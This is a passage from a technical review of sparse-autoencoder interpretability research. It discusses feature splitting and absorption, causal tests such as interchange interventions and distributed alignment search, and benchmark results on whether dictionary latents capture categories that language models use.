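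Rates from different papers are hard to compare. Bussmann and colleagues reported 49 percent for a standard SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, and found each letter spread over three latents on average. The 41 percent above pools all words, whereas averaging over letters gives 22 to 32 percent for Top-K SAEs of that width at an L0 of 20 to 40.

The gaps also arise differently from those in the toy model, where the parent latent's encoder learned an exception for the child. In the Top-K SAEs, the encoder usually still detected the letter, but the letter latent didn't fire because other latents scored higher. When the SAE kept the 20 highest-scoring latents per token, the letter latent had a positive score before that selection on 85 to 96 percent of the words that it missed but a narrower latent caught. A random latent had a positive score on 2 to 12 percent of them.

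That suggests the limit on active latents matters more than width, and an experiment on different models supports this. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent for the prefix "a" fired on at least 88 percent of the inputs starting with "ab", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 latents, the "a" latent fired on only 24 to 39 percent of them, and each of the three prefixes had its own latent. At the largest widths, a general "a" latent returned. But the largest SAEs were also allowed 128 active latents per input, while the smallest were allowed only 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the general "a" latent was no longer lost.

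### Is "starts with S" the right category?

All of these measurements assume that the SAE should have found the first letter as a category, but the model might represent something slightly different. For each letter and each of the 36 SAEs, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70 percent of the words starting with that letter. That latent matched the letter well in only 5 percent of cases. More often, it fired on nearly all of the letter's words, but its total number of tokens was 2.7 times the number that start with the letter. The latent for B, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". The extra tokens often had the letter in second position, so the latent's category was roughly "B near the start".

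Some of the gaps come from the model rather than the SAE. The B latent also missed Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", and no other latent absorbed them. The model only weakly encodes the first letter of such words.

The same paper casts doubt on the idea that absorbing latents are children of the letter. None of the 7,067 it found was contained in the letter latent it took over from, and about half of the tokens they fired on didn't start with the letter. In one SAE, the S latent missed 682 test words, and a single latent for the fragment "st", which also fires on "estanding", absorbed 306 of them. In the toy experiments, by contrast, the child rarely or never occurred without its parent. The pressure toward fewer active latents may well be the same, but these categories overlap instead of nesting, so the proofs about parents and children don't directly apply to them.

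A model might also represent one letter as two categories. For example, Chanin suggests that "is letter L" could mean "is capital L or lowercase L". A probe for the letter would succeed whether the model uses one category or two. If the model does keep the two cases apart, an SAE with one latent for each has the right categories, and no parent is missing. This is only a possibility that the audit builds into its artificial test data, but it applies to any study that starts from a human label.

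### "Female words" and other categories of meaning

Bussmann and colleagues found an example of absorption that doesn't involve spelling. They trained SAEs of six sizes, from 30 to 10,000 latents, on a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired consistently on female words: "she", "her", "girl", and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the closest match still fired on most of these words but not on "Lily" or "Sue", which now each had a separate latent.

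The smaller SAE shows that the category is readable, since a single latent picked out the words without any labels from the researchers. The larger SAE shows that a bigger dictionary can lose part of a category that a smaller one captured. There is very little evidence for the third claim. Bussmann and colleagues write that the gaps obscure the fact that the model treats "Lily" as a female name, but their example rests on where the latents fire. They didn't change the activations to test whether, for example, the model's prediction of "she" after "Lily" depends on the same direction as its prediction after "girl". They also give only one example, which is little evidence of how common such gaps are.

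Broader measurements on meaning are mixed, but they show that large SAEs don't lose every broad category. Peng and colleagues scored latents against labelled hierarchies of places and biological species, as well as prefixes. On average, SAEs with 65,000 or 131,000 latents recovered both broad and narrow levels best. In Gemma 2 2B, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found latents for Reuters and CNN that activated mostly on tokens where a latent for news media also activated. Among 40 such pairs where the broader latent was still fairly specific, 70 percent passed a test of whether one concept was a kind of the other. Weekdays also had their own latents, but these lay outside the latent for "time".

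For months, there is also evidence about the model's behaviour. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied an SAE on layer 8 of Mistral-7B, an open language model. The model arranges the months in a ring, and moving an activation around that ring changes which month it predicts. The SAE spreads the months over many latents. Among the 77 that respond to month names, the 12 most important for representing months supply only 28 percent of the total activation on those words. The model therefore uses a structure that no single latent captures. But because moving around the ring only changes which month is present, it doesn't show whether the model also uses the general category "month", which would be the equivalent of "punctuation".

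### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) started with an output rather than a property of the input, as the researchers in the earlier cases had. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes with the word "during". They looked for a general "say 'during'" unit that was active on all twelve prompts, but found only units that were active on some of them. The units also seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew.

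The dictionaries here were cross-layer transcoders with 300,000 to 30 million units across all of the model's layers. Training them also trades accuracy against sparsity, so similar pressures toward narrow units apply. Ameisen and colleagues treat the result as feature splitting and often group related units by hand to work around it. They also say each narrow unit might stand for something real, such as a particular kind of context that calls for "during".

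This case is the closest to behaviour, because the model does the same thing on every prompt. It also clearly shows that no single unit in the dictionary covers that behaviour. It is harder to say whether the model has an internal category for a unit to match. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activation vector with a fixed vector for that token, so all twelve prompts must share a final step that raises the score for "during". But the model could reach that step by separate routes, with one set of units responding to a mention of a war and another to a description of a meeting. In that case, the narrow units would accurately describe how the model works.

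The routes could also meet earlier, in a general signal to output "during" that later layers act on. In that case, the dictionary would have missed a step in the computation. A transcoder could miss it even without feature splitting, because it approximates only the model's MLP layers, and only imperfectly. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, could carry the general signal instead. We would expect the twelve matching outputs under any of these explanations.

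## How to test for a missing category

Matching outputs cannot show whether a model has one general signal for "during" or several narrow ones, and the same goes for punctuation. Researchers have to change the suspected category inside the model and check whether the output changes as it should. A full test has five steps:

1. Check that the category is readable, and count how many latents it takes to read it.
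2. Estimate a direction for the category.
3. Change the activation vector along that direction and compare the output with a prediction.
4. Repeat the test on members of the category that played no part in step 2.
5. Compare the effect with that of random directions, and with that of all the fragment latents together.

### Reading the category from a few latents

The baseline for step 1 is a probe trained on the full activation vector, because it can use everything the layer represents linearly. Researchers then train probes on only the best latent, the best two, the best five and so on, and measure how quickly performance approaches the baseline as latents are added.

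Suppose that commas, periods and question marks are equally common and that each has its own latent. The best single latent produces no false positives but detects only a third of the punctuation, so its F1 score is 0.5. Two latents reach 0.8 and three reach 1. A single latent for all punctuation would score 1. A gap that is large with one latent but closes with several therefore suggests splitting. If the gap remains no matter how many latents the probe uses, the category may lie in the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

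Chanin and colleagues used such probes in their work on first letters. They first trained a probe on all the latents, with an L1 penalty that pushed most of its weights toward zero. They then trained an ordinary probe on only the $k$ latents with the largest weights, for $k$ from 1 to 15. In one SAE on the earliest layer of Gemma 2 2B, the score for L rose clearly between one latent and two, because capital and lowercase L had separate latents. The score for N hardly changed with $k$. Splits like the one for L typically raised the score by 0.05 to 0.1.

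These scores can make a dictionary look better than it is. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some components frozen at random values got competitive results on this kind of probing. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which applies SAEs to a physics model, describes two safeguards. The researchers chose latents on one set of events and scored them on another, and they compared each candidate with latents that fired about as often.

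### Estimating a direction

Step 2 can use the weight vector of the probe from step 1, a broad latent from a smaller dictionary (such as the latent for female words in the 300-latent SAE), or the average of the sibling latents' decoder directions. The probes on few latents show which latents are siblings. Training a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions could supply more candidates.

In the toy example, all three sources give the same direction. The three sibling latents have decoder directions $(p + c_1)/\sqrt{2}$, $(p + c_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p + c_3)/\sqrt{2}$. Their average, scaled to length 1, is

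$$u = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\left(p + \tfrac{1}{3}(c_1 + c_2 + c_3)\right).$$

A dictionary with only one latent for the three marks would also learn this direction. A standard regularised probe finds it too if we place ordinary words at zero, because nothing makes the probe weight one mark more than another. The direction has a cosine of 0.87 with $p$, so it looks like a good estimate of $p$.

### Swapping part of an activation

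The standard tool for step 3 is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, called the base and the source, and copies part of the source's activation vector into the base's. The model then finishes processing the base with the edited vector. To swap only what lies along a direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher replaces the base's vector $h_b$ with

$$h = h_b + (v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h_b)\,v,$$

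where $h_s$ is the source's vector. Everything perpendicular to $v$ stays as it was.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the model tends to start a new clause after any punctuation mark. Copying the punctuation component from a comma into an ordinary word should then make a new clause more likely. Copying it from a word into a comma should make one less likely, and swapping it between a comma and a period should change nothing. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. One argument for such swaps, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, is that they set each component to a value it actually takes on some input. Steering with a large multiple of a direction doesn't guarantee this.

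Instead of taking the direction to swap from step 2, a researcher can learn it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher states which output each swap should produce. DAS then rotates the source and base activation vectors, copies a fixed number of coordinates from source to base, rotates back and runs the rest of the model. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the outputs match the stated ones as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed.

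Their paper illustrates the need for a rotation with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both inputs are 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden units mixes them. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first input's value from source to base should change the output to true. But copying the first hidden unit gives −0.26, and only values above 0 count as true. If we undo the rotation first, each coordinate holds exactly one input, and copying the first coordinate gives 0.08, which correctly counts as true. A researcher who swapped only single neurons would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent its inputs separately.

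DAS requires a target output for each swap, which researchers usually work out from an explicit algorithm for the task. Nobody has such an algorithm for punctuation. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need one. The researcher lists the possible answers and a rule for how they should carry over from source to base, and the unedited model supplies the expected probabilities. For punctuation, one could measure how likely various continuations are after a real comma, then check whether they are similarly likely after a word that receives the comma's punctuation component. The rule can also require some answers to stay as they were, which would be useful here because swapping the general category shouldn't affect what the model does only after commas.

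An intermediate accuracy is hard to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to judge whether "(A and B) or C" was true. They used DAS to find a place in the model where swapping the supposed final answer worked about 78 percent of the time. They then linked every pair of inputs for which the swap worked in both directions, and looked for groups in which nearly all pairs were linked. In one group, "A and B" was always false, so the answer depended only on C. A component that tracked only C could therefore be mistaken for the final answer on those inputs.

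A punctuation direction could fail in the same way. Swaps might work well between periods and question marks, and between commas and semicolons, but not across the two groups. The model would then have categories such as "ends a sentence" and "ends a clause" instead of the single one the researcher assumed. An average over all marks would hide this, so accuracy is worth reporting for each pair of marks.

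Geiger and colleagues found that perfect accuracy can come from a subspace that represents an abstract relation or from one that represents only the items being related. They fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence made another true when the two differed by a single word. DAS found a subspace that appeared to hold the relation between the two words, for example that "dog" entails "mammal", and every swap gave the predicted answer. But they could break that subspace down into one representation for each word, which showed that the model had stored the two words' identities there. On a second task, a small network judged whether two pairs of items matched, meaning that both pairs contained equal items or both contained unequal items. Accuracy was again perfect, but the subspace for "these two are equal" did not break down into representations of the items.

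### Two units that agree on every known mark

The toy example shows why swaps alone can miss this difference. Suppose a unit in a later layer responds to punctuation in one of two ways. A *category unit* computes $p \cdot x$, the amount of the general punctuation direction in the activation vector $x$. A *member unit* computes $(c_1 + c_2 + c_3)\cdot x$, which is effectively a list of the three marks. Both output 1 for a comma, period or question mark, and 0 for everything else in the example.

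The table shows each unit's output under various changes. The new mark has activation vector $p + c_4$, and the member unit has no entry for it.

| Token and change | Category unit | Member unit |
|---|---|---|
| Comma, unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| Comma, with the comma latent set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Comma, with the average sibling direction $u$ removed | 0 | 0 |
| Comma, with $p$ removed | 0 | 1 |
| New mark, unchanged | 1 | 0 |
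| New mark, with $u$ removed | 0.25 | −0.75 |

Setting the comma latent to zero deletes both $p$ and $c_1$, so both units give 0. Removing $u$ subtracts $p + \tfrac{1}{3}(c_1 + c_2 + c_3)$ from the comma's vector and leaves $\tfrac{2}{3}c_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}c_2 - \tfrac{1}{3}c_3$. The category unit then gives 0 because no $p$ remains, and the member unit gives 0 because the three remaining coefficients add up to 0.

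A change along $u$ affects both units equally on every token, because both put the same weight on $u$. On the new mark, removing $u$ lowers each unit by 0.75, so they differ afterward only because they differed before. A researcher could therefore find a direction with a cosine of 0.87 to the right one, show that removing it stops the model from responding to punctuation, and still have no evidence for a general category.

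Averaging over more marks brings the estimate closer to $p$, with a cosine of 0.98 at thirty marks. But a unit that adds up all thirty member directions would still respond to the average exactly as strongly as a category unit. The two are easier to tell apart if the model first detects each mark with its own neuron and those neurons can't go below zero. Removing the average from a comma then leaves the combined member response at 0.67 with three marks and 0.97 with thirty, while the category unit still falls to 0. How much a broad average can show therefore depends on how later layers read these directions, which the researcher usually doesn't know.

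### Finding the category apart from its members

One way to separate the two hypotheses is to estimate $p$ on its own. In the toy example, this estimate has to come from something other than commas, periods and question marks, because any weighted sum of their vectors that contains some $p$ also contains some of $c_1$, $c_2$ or $c_3$.

Very rare marks may provide an estimate of $p$, because their vectors are close to $p$ if the model represents them as punctuation and little else. Absorption can also help. A general latent that has stopped firing on common marks still has a decoder direction of $p$ in the simple case, so it is a better candidate than the average of its siblings. Differences among commas may provide a third estimate. If the punctuation component is stronger on some commas than on others while the comma component stays the same, the difference between those commas points along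 $p$.

The other way is to use new members, which is the purpose of step 4. The most direct test needs no intervention. If the model responds to $p + c_4$ as it does to the known marks, it can't be relying on a list that omits the new mark. A researcher can also estimate the direction from some marks and intervene on others. A direction estimated from semicolons, dashes and brackets contains nothing specific to commas. Removing it from a comma lowers the category unit from 1 to 0.25 but leaves the member unit, which lists only commas, periods and question marks, at 1.

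Researchers in this field commonly hold out examples, but holding out members of a category is a stricter requirement. A test on new sentences that contain the same three punctuation marks would not distinguish the two units. Mueller and colleagues come closer to this requirement with a task in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. Their benchmark's private test set uses names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data. The held-out words in Chanin and colleagues' spelling experiments served the same purpose.

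A mark that the researcher didn't use to find the direction may still be familiar to the model. A language model has seen many semicolons, for example, and could have learned a separate rule for them. A stricter test would use very rare marks, or an invented symbol that the prompt uses as punctuation. If the model doesn't respond to such a symbol, the researcher should use the probe to check whether the model represents it as punctuation, because the model may have failed to recognise a new member of the category, as with Indonesian "ber-" verbs, rather than failed to use the category.

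Some categories have no members that are new to the model. There are only twelve months, for example, and all of them probably appear thousands of times in its training data. For these categories, the test has to use an independent estimate of the shared direction.

### What to compare the effect with

An effect on the output means little until we know what other interventions would do. Random directions are the easiest comparison, but a weak one. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with $p$, so removing it takes away about 0.04 percent of the punctuation component. A better comparison would apply the same fitting method to an arbitrary group of tokens, such as a comma, "dog" and "seven". If the method finds a "category direction" that works just as well on new members of that group, then its success with punctuation is not evidence of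 a category.

Another useful comparison is a partly random SAE, in which some components are frozen at random values. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that these SAEs also did well on a causal editing test, in which researchers try to change one property of the model's answer without changing others. Success on this test is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own units.

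The most informative test for a missing category compares removing $p$ with setting all the fragment latents to zero together. On a comma, setting the comma, period and question mark latents to zero takes the category unit to 0, and so does removing $p$. On the new mark, none of the three latents fires, so setting them to zero leaves the category unit at 1, while removing $p$ still takes it to 0. This difference would show that the model uses something the dictionary lacks. If the two interventions had the same effect on every member, including new ones, the dictionary would cover the category with a group of latents, and the researcher would only need to identify the group.

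The two interventions also have different side effects. If a later unit reads only $c_1$, setting the comma latent to zero changes that unit's input from 1 to 0, whereas removing $p$ leaves it at 1. A researcher should therefore measure a behaviour that depends on the particular punctuation mark, as well as the one that supposedly depends on punctuation in general.

### What counts as using a category

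A real model needn't fit either hypothesis exactly. A later unit could mix the two:

$$r(x) = \alpha\,(p \cdot x) + (1-\alpha)\,(c_1 + c_2 + c_3)\cdot x$$

The unit outputs 1 on every known mark whatever the value of $\alpha$, so we can't determine the mixture from ordinary examples. It outputs $\alpha$ on a new mark and $1 - \alpha$ on a known mark with $p$ removed. We can calculate $\alpha$ from either output, and it is 1 if the unit depends only on the category and 0 if it depends only on the list.

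One working definition is that a model uses a category to the extent that its later layers respond alike to the category's members, including new ones. The category doesn't need a single latent, a single neuron or a name that people would recognise. The definition includes new members because a list of separate rules can produce the same response to every member it covers.

A model treats two tokens alike only with respect to a particular response. For example, it can treat commas and periods alike when detecting whether a clause has ended, but differently when predicting whether the next word is capitalised. It would then be using the punctuation category for the first task and a narrower one for the second. Whether a model treats two tokens alike can also depend on the layer and the token position, as it did in the spelling experiments on Gemma 2 2B.

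The definition is weakest for closed categories, such as months, whose members are fixed. A model with twelve separate rules that all produced the same response would treat every month alike, and there is no new month to test it on. Only an intervention on the shared direction could distinguish those rules from a single rule for the whole category. Some people may feel that twelve identical rules don't amount to using a category, but whether they do doesn't affect predictions of what the model does with ordinary text.

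### Pathways the model does not normally use

The test so far relies on the assumption that if swapping a direction changes the output, the model ordinarily uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this assumption can be false, particularly when researchers use DAS to search for the direction.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units. The hidden vector is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit tracks $x$ but has no connection to the output. The second could change the output but is always 0. The third does the work. Now swap along the direction halfway between the first two units, from an input $x'$ into an input $x$. The hidden vector becomes

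$$\left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\; \frac{x' - x}{2},\; x\right),$$

and the output is $(x' - x) + x = x'$. The swap works perfectly, although it leaves the third unit alone. The first unit supplied the information about $x'$, and the swap pushed it into the second unit, which is normally silent.

For punctuation, DAS could likewise find a direction that combines two components. One marks punctuation but affects nothing, and the other can start a new clause but normally doesn't respond to punctuation. Swapping values along this direction would change the output as predicted, so the model would appear to use a category that it only represents.

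Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. To correctly predict "Mary", the model keeps track of which name came first. They used DAS to look for this information in an MLP layer that earlier research had found to be unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model on average preferred the wrong name after the swap.

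| Swap | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output eliminated most of the effect, and swapping the whole vector made the model slightly *more* confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. There were also effective directions in the MLP layer after its weights were replaced with random ones, which suggests that these directions reveal little about what the layer has learned.

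Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the third unit of the toy network also fails the check for a disconnected part, although Makelov and colleagues regard that unit as the genuine one. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, swapping the third unit gives 5, as it should, but the swap gives only 1.8 after the part of the unit's direction that can't affect the output is removed. They also note that the swap in the MLP layer changed the model's actual answer at most 4.2 percent of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything.

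Both points have merit. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the roles in the toy network depend on how it is described, since rotating the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the one the network uses to compute its output. Their argument about real models assumes that components such as MLP layers are meaningful units. They defend the 4.2 percent accuracy by arguing that several components usually share a task, so a component that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

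A test for a missing category can avoid much of this dispute by intervening in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. Everything that earlier layers have computed at a token position passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the edit. The Gemma Scope SAEs that Chanin and colleagues studied also read from the residual stream. Swapping the whole vector is an easy further check. If that doesn't change the output but a swap along one direction does, the direction needs a closer look. A direction from a probe or a smaller dictionary is also less prone to the problem than one from DAS, because nobody chose it for its effect on the output.

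Intervening on any direction can also produce activation vectors unlike any that the model produces on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common interventions, including DAS and SAE reconstruction, often do this. It can happen even when every swapped value is natural. Suppose that natural vectors fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point about $1.41r$ from the centre, outside the disc. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate a normally inactive pathway, which may even produce the predicted output.

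This worry is serious for the table row that separated the two units most cleanly. Removing $p$ from a comma leaves $c_1$ alone, which the model never produces, because the parent feature is present whenever a child is. Later layers have not been trained on such a vector, so their response to it may be poor evidence of how they handle real commas. Grant and colleagues reduced this kind of divergence in a model with 7 billion parameters, without losing accuracy, by adding a training term that keeps edited vectors close to natural ones. But no natural vector contains $c_1$ without $p$, so this edited vector has no natural counterpart to stay close to. The response to an unedited new mark is therefore better evidence, when there is a new mark to test.

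### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS looks for the category with a rotation, which is a linear map. More complicated maps could find a category that the model encodes in a more complicated way, but with no limit on the map, the test becomes uninformative. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, some map will match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it.

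The main assumptions are that a layer's activation vector keeps all the information about the input and that some vector at that layer can produce each possible output. An unrestricted map can then recover the whole input from the vector, compute what the hypothesis predicts for a swap, and output an edited vector that makes the model produce that prediction. The map does the computation that the researcher wanted to find in the model. A test on punctuation that used such a map would appear to confirm a general category and a list of separate marks equally well.

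Their experiments show that this happens in practice. On the task with Mary and John, nonlinear maps reached near-perfect interchange accuracy even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, accuracy followed the model's own ability much more closely and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. Muratore and Mathis cite this work as their reason for using only linear maps.

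*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses the label "what-then-where" for methods, such as DAS, that first fix a hypothesis and then search for its location. The more freely such a method can search, the less its success supports the hypothesis. Testing on new members of the category is also a partial safeguard here. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned to handle particular names rather than finding a general variable. A map that memorised commas, periods and question marks should likewise fail on semicolons.

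Using only linear maps is a reasonable default for punctuation, since an SAE already represents features as directions. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the preference, and they found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. The restriction can also produce false negatives. A swap along one direction will miss part of any category that spans several, and a larger linear subspace would not recover a category that the model encodes nonlinearly.

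## What causal tests have found

Several research groups have tested whether latents match what a model computes by swapping them or switching them off. Most started with a variable the model probably uses, such as the continent a city is in, and checked how well a dictionary captures it. The match is often poor, though fragmentation is rarely the only possible reason.

### Latents against raw coordinates

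The widest comparison is in MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Part of it scores methods on how well they locate a given causal variable inside a model. The researchers write a simple account of how the model does a task and pick a variable from it. They then count how often an interchange intervention at the proposed location changes the output as the account predicts.

One account of how the model answers multiple-choice questions is that it first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer is the second option in the base question and the fourth in the source question, and the two questions use different letters. Copying the position from the source into the base should make the model give the letter of the base question's fourth option, while copying the letter should make it give the source's letter. The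 RAVEL task tests facts about cities. Copying the continent from Tokyo into Paris should change the model's answer about the continent but not its answer about the language. In two-digit addition, the variable is whether the ones digits produce a carry.

The benchmark covers four models but has SAE scores only for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have public SAEs. The researchers chose latents by giving each one a switch and training the switches so that swapping the selected latents produced the predicted outputs as often as possible. They selected raw entries of the activation vector, which they call neurons, in the same way. The table also includes DAS, which learns its own directions, and a swap of the whole vector. Scores are percentages averaged over layers, with Gemma first and Llama second.

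| Variable | DAS | Raw entries | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 / 75 | 66 / 68 | 64 / 64 | 48 / 53 |
| City's country | 57 / 58 | 53 / 53 | 49 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
| City's language | 62 / 63 | 54 / 58 | 53 / 55 | 45 / 47 |
| Answer's position, science questions | 76 / 74 | 63 / 69 | 54 / 55 | 43 / 47 |
| Answer's letter, science questions | 88 / 88 | 82 / 85 | 70 / 74 | 63 / 68 |
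| Answer's position, colour questions | 77 / 77 | 63 / 66 | 51 / 58 | 44 / 46 |
| Answer's letter, colour questions | 95 / 94 | 84 / 86 | 73 / 80 | 61 / 77 |
| Carry in addition | 31 / 54 | 33 / 47 | 32 / 38 | 29 / 35 |

DAS did best almost everywhere, as expected, because it is the only method that builds its directions for the variable being tested. The comparison between SAE latents and raw entries is more informative, because an SAE is supposed to provide better units than the raw entries. The latents never did better, scoring 6 to 14 points lower on the multiple-choice variables and 1 to 4 points lower on the facts about cities.

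Feature splitting can't explain the low scores just by spreading a category over many latents, because the selection procedure could pick any number of latents. If "the answer is in second position" were spread over thirty latents, the procedure could have selected all thirty and swapped them together.

The content of the fragments could still affect the scores, though. Suppose a latent fires on French cities, and its decoder direction contains both "Europe" and "France", just as the comma latent's direction contained both punctuation and comma. Swapping it for a latent that fires on Japanese cities correctly changes the continent, but it also changes the country. Half of the RAVEL prompts ask about an attribute that the swap should leave unchanged, so the model would get many of those wrong. No selection of such latents could change the continent without also changing the country. The scores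 are consistent with this explanation but don't favor it over others. SAE latents scored 2 and 4 points lower than raw entries on continents and 4 and 3 points lower on countries, so they did not do noticeably worse on the broader attribute.

Reconstruction error is a competing explanation. If part of a variable lies in the portion of the activation vector that the SAE fails to rebuild, swapping latents can't change that part. Leaving the error out of the edited vector doesn't help, because the model then runs on a damaged activation. Raw entries have no reconstruction error. An SAE also has many more latents than the vector has entries, which gives the selection procedure more chances to select the wrong ones, particularly on the colour questions, where it had only about 100 training examples.

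Mueller and colleagues also tried principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. These have no sparsity penalty, so they avoid the splitting that sparsity causes, yet they scored slightly below SAE latents on every city variable in both models. So a set of units can score below the raw activation entries on this benchmark even without splitting.

The variables do seem to be present, apart from the carry, for which even DAS got weak results. Muratore and Mathis's method, which is based on declared answers, matched supervised alignment on the benchmark without hand-built pairs of prompts. This makes it less likely that DAS succeeds only because someone supplied the right algorithm in advance.

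*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition based on MIB. One team entered the part on causal variables, with two extensions of DAS. Both add nonlinear functions during training, and one also adds a small neural network. In Llama, the score for continents rose from 75 to 83 or 84, for countries from 58 to 70, and for languages from 63 to 72. The score for the carry did not improve. Evidently, the linear DAS scores for the first three were not the highest possible. But Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method may itself learn to compute the variable, the problem that Sutter and colleagues had identified, and they ask for more controls before anyone concludes that the model contains what the method found. The version without the extra network did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring.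 Neither version used SAE latents, so the competition adds no evidence on how they compare with raw entries.

### A task with known variables

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), the team that had warned about misleading subspaces, picked a task that researchers already understood and looked for its variables among the latents. Their paper, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used GPT-2 small and sentences in which John gives something to Mary. Earlier work had identified the attention heads that do this task and three variables they pass along: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

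They first built a reference dictionary using labels. For each value of each variable, they averaged the activation vectors of all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. To edit a variable, they subtracted the vector for its old value and added the vector for its new one. More than 80 percent of the time, the edited model gave the same answer as it did with activations from a prompt that really had the new value, so it is reasonable to treat the three variables as ones the model uses.

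They then trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the same kind of prompt and looked at the queries of one attention head, the vectors it uses to select which earlier tokens to read from. The order of the names has only two values, so two latents would be enough, but the SAEs repeatedly learned ten or more, which the researchers called over-splitting. Each latent fired on a small subset of the prompts with a given order. The subsets hardly overlapped, and the researchers could find no clear meaning in them.

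To test whether the latents were tracking quirks of the training data, Makelov and colleagues retrained the SAEs with different random seeds and different prompts. The latents for name order resembled one another more than chance would predict, which is evidence against pure overfitting. They also reproduced the effect in a toy model whose data form two round clouds of points. A randomly initialised SAE with enough latents reached a lower loss than an ideal one with a single latent per cloud, whatever the strength of the penalty and even with unlimited data. This fits Dorrell's later result that, given enough latents, an L1 penalty favours ever finer divisions of the data.

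Name order is probably the clearest example in language models of a category that the model uses but an SAE splits into fragments. The edits that changed the model's answers included edits to the queries of a group of heads that includes this one. But name order is not a parent category in the usual sense, because the fragments do not correspond to recognisable subcategories like commas and periods. The researchers also note that the result is not necessarily a failure, because a two-valued variable might not be part of the best sparse description of the activations.

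The researchers also found that SAEs can miss a variable through what they called occlusion. The same queries represent both names, and removing either name changed the model's preference for the right one by about 0.5, when that preference is typically about 3.3. Yet the SAEs learned latents for many of the names that appear once and few of the repeated ones. The vectors for the repeated names are slightly shorter, so leaving them out adds less reconstruction error. When the researchers shrank the other names' vectors, latents for the repeated names appeared, and more appeared the more they shrank them. An SAE can therefore miss a variable the model uses because another variable in the same place has slightly larger vectors.

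In the version published a year later under the same title, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) report that newer SAEs, which have a fixed number of active latents, did much better on one of the tests. These SAEs could edit the variables about as well as the labelled dictionary by removing one latent and adding another. This supersedes the 2024 finding that SAEs offer much poorer control, at least for SAEs trained on the task's own prompts. It doesn't rule out over-splitting, because in the more successful form of the test the researchers chose the best latents afresh for every edit. Suppose ten latents all indicate that Mary comes first, but only one of them fires on any given prompt. Replacing that one would be enough, so the dictionary would pass without having one latent that represents name order. A more extreme dictionary, with one latent for every combination of names and order, could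 make any edit by replacing the entire vector. To check for this, Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the activation each edit removed.

### A step that goes missing

In 2026, researchers tested cross-layer transcoders on a network built by hand, so its variables were known for certain. These transcoders are relatives of SAEs, and Anthropic uses them to trace computations. Each unit reads the activations at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and every later one.

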